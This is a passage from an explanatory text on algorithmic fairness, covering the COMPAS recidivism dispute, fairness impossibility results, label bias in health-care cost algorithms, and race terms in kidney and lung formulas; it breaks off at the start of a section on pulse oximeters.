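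The label also mixes serious and minor offences. A judge deciding on release mostly worries about violence, but an arrest for drug possession counts as recidivism too. Defendants who stay in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again, and this selective-labels problem also complicates comparisons between algorithms and judges.

### Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where the sheriff's office used it mainly for decisions about release before trial. The journalists obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 2016. In a sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing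 a court date.

For the main comparison they used 7,214 people and treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk". The figures for the two largest racial groups were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
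| Share with a new arrest, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The third row gives the false positive rate and the fourth gives the false negative rate. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a score above low. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

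Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that similar shares of both groups were later rearrested among people the tool had labeled higher risk. The label therefore meant about the same thing for each group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists who also responded to ProPublica, showed that COMPAS was calibrated by race across its range of scores. Chouldechova confirmed both points, at least approximately, using the same data.

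The scores were not calibrated by sex. About 61% of men with high scores had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a judge who interpreted a high score the same way for both would have overestimated women's risk of rearrest. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found an error in the data: ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of records only if they had no new arrest. This raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the last row of the table because it adds people with new arrests to the group that scored higher risk. ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the error barely changes the false positive rate, which covers only people with no new arrest, or the false negative rate, since the extra people had a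 similar mix of scores.

### Chouldechova's identity

Both sides had their figures right, and the two results follow from each other. Chouldechova, who later worked on the Bogotá study, proved this with a short formula:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the group's base rate of new arrests. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flags as higher risk. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom it does not flag. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. Northpointe defended the tool by arguing that PPV was about equal for the two groups, while ProPublica complained about FPR and FNR.

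The formula follows from counting. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that number by the $(1-p)N$ people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 people with a new arrest and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate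 of about 17%. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but a person with no new arrest is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

With the same PPV and FNR and Broward County's base rates of 51.4% and 39.4%, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. So any tool with this level of accuracy that met Northpointe's standard would show a large part of the gap that ProPublica found.

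The gap can still cause harm. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone who scored above low risk, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average $12 \times (0.45 - 0.23)$, or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants with no new arrest. Chouldechova also checked whether longer criminal records explained the difference in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk score that white defendants had, and 1.7 times the odds after adjustment for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. The consequences would be different if a high score led to help instead of punishment, as it does in some probation programmes.

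A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by changing PPV or the false negative rates. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, while keeping PPV at the white defendants' level, would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which many people consider unfair in itself and which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

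### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not need a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, every score matches the actual share with the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
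- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in each group.

No scoring method can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. Let $a$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $b$ the average score of people without it. Then

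$$p = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-a}.$$

The two balance conditions require $a$ and $b$ to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ make the fraction undefined.

When base rates are equal, a method can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for deciding whom to release. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of experts who write down probabilities, so abandoning algorithms would not avoid the conflict.

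### When policing produces the base rates

These proofs take the label as given. In Broward County, the 51% and 39% are arrest rates, and the gap could come from differences in offending, policing or both. Chouldechova called this a key limitation because a fairness test based on arrest data may be misleading if police catch offenders from one group more often.

Rearrest data can be very misleading. Suppose that exactly 500 people in each of the same two groups of 1,000 reoffend. Police arrest all 500 in the first group but only 300 in the second, so the recorded base rates are still 50% and 30%. Suppose the tool flags 60% of reoffenders in both groups, whether or not the police catch them, and flags no one else. In the second group, it flags 180 reoffenders whom the police arrest and 120 whom they miss. The records count those 120 as false positives even though they reoffended, and contain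 no other false positives.

Everyone the tool flagged in the second group had therefore reoffended. The tool's true PPV is 100% in that group and 60% in the first, although the recorded PPV is 60% in both. Its true false positive rate is 0% in the second group and 40% in the first, a wider gap than the recorded 17% and 40%. The impossibility theorem does not make this gap unavoidable, because the true base rates are equal.

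Different assumptions lead to different answers, and the Broward records alone aren't enough to determine which is right. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that no evidence supports the presumption that Black Americans offend at a significantly higher rate. They also acknowledge that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, which weakens their position as well as their opponents'. Their evidence of unequal arrests is strongest for drugs, where surveys provide a measure independent of arrests, and it would be a mistake to assume the same gap for robbery or assault.

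Neither unequal error rates nor equal predictive value is enough to show how well a tool measures risk, because both depend on whether arrests track offending equally in the two groups.

### How more information can make a prediction worse

Given enough data, an extra feature won't worsen an algorithm's predictions of the label, because the algorithm will ignore the feature if it is useless. Developers usually assume that extra features can therefore only help, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that they can worsen predictions of the true outcome, with neighbourhood as the main example.

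Suppose two men each have three past arrests. One lives where police record 60% of offences, so his arrests suggest about five offences. The other lives where they record 30%, so his suggest about ten. People in both neighbourhoods commit six offences on average, and we assume each man's future offending will fall halfway between his past level and that average. The first man will then commit 5.5 offences and the second will commit 8, but police will record 3.3 of the first man's offences (60%) and 2.4 of the second man's (30%).

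An algorithm that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A court that reads this as a forecast of crime will think he is more dangerous than the second man, when he is in fact less dangerous. Without neighbourhood, the algorithm would give both men the same score, which is also wrong, but less so. The best use of neighbourhood would be to lower the first man's score, but an algorithm trained on arrests will not learn to do that.

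The general result needs some notation. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the label, $X$ the features already in the model and $Z$ the feature that a developer might add. The smaller model predicts $\hat{Y}_X = E[Y' \mid X]$, the average label of people with the same $X$, and the larger one predicts $\hat{Y}_{X,Z} = E[Y' \mid X, Z]$. If

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X) \le 0,$$

then the smaller model has a mean squared error on the true outcome at least as low as the larger one's. In words, the condition is that among people who look alike on the existing features, those with higher scores from the larger model do not tend to offend more. If the larger model's prediction is linear in $Z$, it is enough for $Z$ to be related to arrest in one direction and to offending in the other, among people with the same $X$.

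This is likely when a feature has little effect on offending but a person's record depends on both. Neighbourhood is such a feature if police presence varies a lot between neighbourhoods and behaviour varies little. The problem disappears if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, and more information then helps as usual.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then compared two models trained on real new arrests, using data on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model used age and number of past arrests, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending that depended on age, past arrests and whether the arrest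 was in a heavily policed district, with a number $\rho$ setting the effect of the district. When $\rho$ was negative, people arrested in heavily policed districts reoffended less than others of the same age and record. The smaller model predicted reoffending better when $\rho$ was negative, and the larger one did better when $\rho$ was sufficiently positive.

Because the researchers chose $\rho$, the exercise can't show which case describes the real county. A developer can check from the data how neighbourhood relates to arrest, but needs outside evidence or an argument about how the police work to judge how it relates to offending. A negative $\rho$ is more plausible than it might seem, because it requires only that the same record reflect fewer offences in heavily policed districts, not that people there be more law-abiding overall.

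### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers hold that making risk scores fairer makes them less accurate and so leads to more crime. They have a point if accuracy means matching the label in the data. If an algorithm has already found the rule with the fewest errors on its data, a fairness requirement that excludes this rule can't reduce errors on that data. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, accept the trade-off and try to reduce it. They propose minimising a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives while letting false negative rates differ slightly between groups, because requiring exact equality rules out many good solutions.

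Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to how the loss of accuracy from fairer predictions is usually measured. They trained a standard statistical model on the Broward data, then looked for versions that classified Black and other defendants as high risk at equal rates. In the most equal version, accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. They consider this loss misleading because "accuracy" here means agreement with a racially biased label. As with groups A and B, a fairer rule can look less accurate only because the records are skewed.

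The paper's results support a weaker conclusion than its title states. It switches the meaning of "false positive" partway through, but its explanation indicates which errors changed. Under the fairer model, the number of defendants wrongly called high risk fell from 63 to 2 among Black defendants and from 27 to 1 among others. The number called low risk who then had a new arrest rose from 107 to 250 among Black defendants and from 124 to 171 among others. The model apparently equalized errors by calling very few defendants high risk.

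Missed arrests can't justify flagging fewer people of every race. If police overlook many offences by white defendants, an accurate model should flag more white defendants. Flagging fewer people is easier to justify if the court cares only about violence. In ProPublica's data, 2,809 of 6,172 defendants had a new arrest of any kind within two years, but in a separate sample only 652 of 4,020 had one for a violent crime, so a model that flags few people might be closer to what a judge needs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did not measure this directly and had no data on actual reoffending. They showed that fairness need not reduce accuracy about the true outcome, but not that this holds in Broward County.

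They also report that a model trained on these records was more unequal than the records. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, the ratio fell from 0.48 in the records to 0.38 in the model's predictions. This is believable because turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate a modest difference between groups. But they call the Broward records COMPAS's training data, although Northpointe had built COMPAS years before it scored these defendants. The result is about a new model, so it doesn't show that COMPAS amplified the bias in its own data.

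The article also argues that several models often predict a label equally well, so a developer can sometimes choose a less discriminatory one without losing accuracy. Developers should look for such models, but Chouldechova's identity constrains any model they choose while the recorded base rates differ.

### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban covers predictions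 about people, so it does not apply to forecasts of where crime will happen, like PredPol's.

The word "solely" limits the ban. Tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending remain legal, but count as high-risk, if they do not rely on profiling alone. A score like COMPAS, which draws on criminal history and is read by officials alongside a case file, probably belongs in this category, though courts have not yet settled how far the ban reaches.

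The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Developers will then have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use, but it requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. For a recidivism score, these would include the assumption that arrests represent crimes.

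## Health care: cost used for need, and race written into formulas

Researchers who study recidivism scores seldom have an independent record of who reoffended. Hospital files, however, contain diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings as well as bills, so researchers can compare an algorithm's label with patients' actual health. A 2019 study that used such files to do this is probably the clearest demonstration of label bias in a working system.

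### A programme for patients with complex needs

American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and better coordination between their doctors. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

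The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that ranked its patients by score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary-care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

The main sample covered 2013 to 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance. The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

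### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score was well calibrated against that label. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the algorithm against the outcome it was built to predict would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients' illnesses were also more severe at any given score, with higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more kidney failure and anaemia. Using earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in diabetes control alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

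Both results are possible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The gap was still $1,144 among people with the same specific illnesses.

Some invented figures show how this affects a score. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's bills and $1,600 to a Black patient's. A correct prediction of $8,000 then describes a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the cost and $H$ the number of conditions, the hospital's data showed

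$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}].$$

A more accurate prediction of cost would not remove the second gap, since the gap is a consequence of predicting cost accurately.

Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they had more illnesses (1.9 active conditions against 1.2). The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with white patients who are equally ill.

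Lack of insurance cannot explain the shortfall in this sample. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the difficulty of getting to appointments, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with illness going untreated until it becomes urgent. An algorithm trained on those costs gives lower priority for extra care to people who received too little care in the past.

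The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often than equally ill white patients, more of their illnesses will be missing from the count, and the true health gap at each score will be larger than the study reports.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues compared the lowest-ranked white patient above a threshold, such as the 97th percentile, with the highest-ranked Black patient below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, the two swapped places. The researchers repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

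The simulation shows how large the health gap was, but it does not predict what a well-designed algorithm would do. It used the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the score was meant to forecast, information no algorithm would have in advance. It also only replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients, so sicker white patients below the threshold never moved up.

### Three labels for the same patients

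A second experiment better shows what developers could achieve. The researchers trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the data, without race, and tested them on the rest. The algorithms differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The table describes the patients each algorithm ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

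| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2% against 18.7%), which care management is best placed to reduce. These programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money therefore has little reason to prefer total cost as a label, and avoidable cost would serve it better.

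Developers understandably chose total cost, because insurers record it thoroughly, it rises with illness, and reducing it is one of the programme's aims. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Illness is an imperfect label too, because the purpose is to find people who will benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but none of the three labels measures whether they do.

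Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the sample, features or training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

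This remedy is simpler than most fairness methods proposed for recidivism scores because it doesn't need a separate threshold for each race or a rule that equalizes error rates. But it requires a better label, which courts usually lack.

### How much the doctors corrected

The hospital's doctors and administrators made some of the decisions themselves. They enrolled 1.3% of the sample, counting each patient once a year, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the Black share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had kept the number enrolled from each percentile of risk but picked the patients at random. They describe the doctors as correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

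Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Those patients would also have been sicker, accounting for 6.4% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients the hospital enrolled and 3.4% for a random draw. Having doctors review the scores did little to offset the choice of label, though they may have considered things that a count of illnesses leaves out, such as whether a patient wanted the programme, and administrative rules on eligibility also limited their choices.

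### Knee pain: the patient's report as the label

Sometimes the biased label is a doctor's judgement. Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or the grading system may overlook painful damage. The usual system is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade of 1957. *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, a set of lecture slides by Obermeyer, traces it to studies of coal miners in Lancashire that did not mention the subjects' race or sex.

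Most medical image algorithms learn to reproduce radiologists' grades, so they would repeat any such oversight. Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 others for validation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a survey of the field.

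They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared people whose knees were equally damaged. The gap shrank by 9% when they used the radiologists' grades to measure damage, and by 43% when they used the network's predictions. The predictions also explained more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grades did. Networks trained without Black, lower-income or less-educated patients did worse than networks trained on equally large but more diverse samples.

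Severity grades help to decide who is offered surgery. When the researchers replaced the radiologists' grade with the network's in a simulation, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery doubled among people in severe pain. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, is quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) as saying that "the pain is in the knee", which overstates the result a little. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained, and a pattern that predicts pain may not cause it. The simulation also cannot show whether the additional patients would feel better after an operation. Still, the study is good evidence that doctors' grades left out something visible in the X-rays, and that an algorithm trained to agree with doctors would have left it out too.

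### Methods for finding a biased label

In both studies the researchers already suspected a particular label, but a developer would want a warning before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposed AEquity, a method for finding signs that a label selects different kinds of people in different groups.

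AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. It trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and tracks how quickly the reconstruction errors shrink. It uses the resulting curve to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the patterns in a group. If the estimates for Black and white patients labelled "high risk" are far apart, the two sets of patients probably differ, and the label may be biased.

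Gulamali and colleagues tested this method on the labels from the care-management study, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 39% more records. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method detected bias in the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown to be biased, but not in the one they had recommended.

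The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the right answer was known beforehand. The patients may not have been real either, since Obermeyer and colleagues could publish only a synthetic copy of their data. The method also doesn't show why two groups differ. High-risk Black and white patients might have different diseases even if the label were perfect, and a label could miss illness in both groups in ways that make them look alike.

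There is even less evidence from practice. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. About 85% reported that their method reduced bias, but none had tested it in a real clinical setting. Only three changed the outcome that the algorithm predicted, and two of those were the care-management and knee studies. Most of the others kept the original outcome and adjusted the data, the features or the final scores.

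Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that reviewers should question the label before looking at any measure of fairness. They offer ten prompts for ethics committees and journal editors, and warn that a label can record "undertesting rather than disease". The advice is sensible, but they report no trial of whether the prompts help reviewers catch more biased labels. For now, comparing the label with an independent measure of what the user wants to know is still the most convincing method.

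### A kidney estimate with and without race

The care-management algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race. Other medical tools included race in their formulas, and the best known is a formula for estimating how well the kidneys work.

Doctors measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. A formula published in 2009 became a standard way to do this. For a man whose creatinine level $S$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the estimate is

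$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159 \text{ [if Black]}.$$

Take two men aged 55, one white and one Black, who both have a creatinine level of 3.5. The white man's estimate is

$$141 \times 0.1936 \times 0.6795 = 18.5,$$

and the Black man's is $18.5 \times 1.159 = 21.5$. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. The white man qualifies and the Black man does not, although their blood tests are identical.

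The Black man would qualify only when his creatinine reached about 3.7, whereas a white man of his age would qualify at about 3.3. If the estimate without the multiplier falls by three units a year, the multiplier delays him by about 11 months. Waiting time strongly affects who is offered a kidney, so he could rank behind someone whose kidneys were no worse than his.

### The reasons for the multiplier, and the case for keeping it

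The multiplier came from the studies behind the formula and its 1999 predecessor, in which Black participants had better directly measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. Researchers suggested that this was because Black people had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. The evidence for this explanation was weak, and an average difference would be little help in estimating a particular patient's muscle mass. The formula also required a yes-or-no answer about race, with no guidance for someone who had one Black parent.

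But Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the statistical difference persisted among people with chronic kidney disease even after they accounted for body composition and many other influences on creatinine. Removing the race term from a creatinine formula without replacing it therefore introduces a systematic error for Black patients.

Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed a new formula without race in 2021, measured the size of these errors by comparing the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function in about 4,000 people. They reported the median error for each group.

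| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 formula replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size for Black patients, and it was less accurate than the earlier formula for everyone else. The choice between the formulas therefore depends partly on which error does more harm.

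An overestimate of kidney function can delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. An underestimate can lead doctors to reduce the dose of a drug or withhold it. For example, doctors should not prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, when the estimate is below 30. A Black patient whose estimate was 28 without the multiplier scored 32 with it, and so could keep taking the drug. Low estimates can also exclude people from some cancer treatments and clinical trials, or from donating a kidney to a relative. The 2021 formula's overestimates could delay diagnosis for white patients.

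These are stronger reasons against simply deleting the multiplier than for keeping it. Black Americans develop kidney failure at several times the white rate, so delaying their treatment is an especially serious error. Cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, is a better replacement than race. Inker and colleagues found that a formula using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate and had smaller differences between racial groups. The cystatin C test costs more than creatinine alone and fewer laboratories offer it, but doctors can order it when a decision depends on a few units.

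### Corrected waiting times

In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new formula for all adults and wider use of cystatin C. Under the new formula, the 55-year-old man in the example has an estimate of 19.8 whatever his race, so he qualifies for waiting time.

The national transplant network barred race-based estimates in 2022. In January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to identify Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to apply to have the lost time credited to them. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years. More than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

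The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so some people who would otherwise have been next in line had to wait longer. That is a real loss to them, although their earlier position depended partly on a formula that had delayed others. The correction also did nothing for patients who had died waiting, or whose doctors had never referred them because their estimated kidney function looked too good.

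### Lung function

Race terms in lung tests also make Black patients look healthier, in this case by lowering the standard they have to meet. The patient blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out. Software divides the result by the amount it predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, American software reduced the prediction for Black patients, typically by 10–15%.

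Suppose a Black man breathes out 3.0 litres and the prediction for a white man of his age and height is 4.0 litres. Without a race term, his result is 75% of the predicted volume, below the 80% that doctors have often treated as the lower limit of normal. A 15% reduction for race lowers the prediction to 3.4 litres and raises his result to 88%, which looks healthy.

The practice has a long history. Samuel Cartwright, a physician and slaveholder in Louisiana, reported in the 1850s that Black people had weaker lungs and claimed that forced labour was good for them. Later surveys of apparently healthy people found smaller average lung volumes among Black Americans, which some researchers attributed to body shape, because a person with longer legs and a shorter trunk has less room for lungs at the same height. Body shape accounts for only part of the difference. Polluted air, childhood infections,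 poor nutrition and hazardous work can also reduce lung volume, and all are more common among poor people. If they explain much of the rest, the race term treated the effects of deprivation as normal for Black people.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same reference values for everyone. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the change would raise the number of Black Americans classified as having one broad type of lung impairment by 141% and lower the number of white Americans by 69%. They also estimated that annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $500 million for white veterans. The old and new standards predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well.

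As with kidneys, a worse-looking result helps some patients and harms others. It can bring earlier treatment, disability benefits or a higher place on a lung transplant list. It can also make a surgeon reluctant to remove a lung tumour, or disqualify an applicant from a job such as firefighting. Doctors can reduce these harms by using other evidence of fitness, such as an exercise test, when a patient is close to a threshold.

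### The Section 1557 rule

Since 2024, a US regulation has dealt specifically with discrimination through tools like these. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation covers any tool that supports decisions about patient care, whether it is a machine-learning system, a formula or a paper flowchart. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains its requirements. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services.)

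A general ban on discriminating through such tools took effect in July 2024. Since May 2025, hospitals, doctors and insurers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources, and on what it knew about the tool.

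The office uses the old kidney formula as an example. The regulation doesn't forbid it, but a hospital that keeps using it must try to ensure that patients marked "Black" do not lose referrals or transplant listings they would otherwise have received. Switching to the newer formula is the obvious way to comply. The office expects to examine the use of race more closely than the use of age, which more often has a clinical justification.

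In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended it to gender identity. The ruling did not affect the provision on decision tools, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it may still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, noted that the change applies only to Title VI. The regulation on decision tools therefore remains in force in late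 2026. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain whether the department would now act against a tool whose unequal effects were unintended.

This uncertainty matters most for algorithms like the one that predicted cost. A kidney formula that uses race as an input clearly falls under the duty to identify and reduce risk. The care-management algorithm did not use race, so a hospital would have no specific duty to examine it for racial bias. It could still breach the general ban, but a regulator would have to show that choosing cost as the label amounted to discrimination, and the developer had chosen it for ordinary business reasons.

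## Cameras and sensors that work worse on darker skin

Patrol maps and care-management scores are flawed because they rely on records of how institutions treated people. A measuring device can disadvantage a group without such records. If engineers design and test it mostly on light-skinned people, it may be less accurate for everyone else, and a hospital that applies the same rule to every patient will then make more mistakes about those with darker skin.

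Sometimes the cause is physical. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light, so it changes the signal a light-based sensor receives, and a camera on a dim street captures less detail in a dark face. In other cases the image has enough detail, but the model was trained on too few similar faces to interpret it well. More varied training images can help with the second problem, but they can't restore detail the camera didn't capture.

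### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

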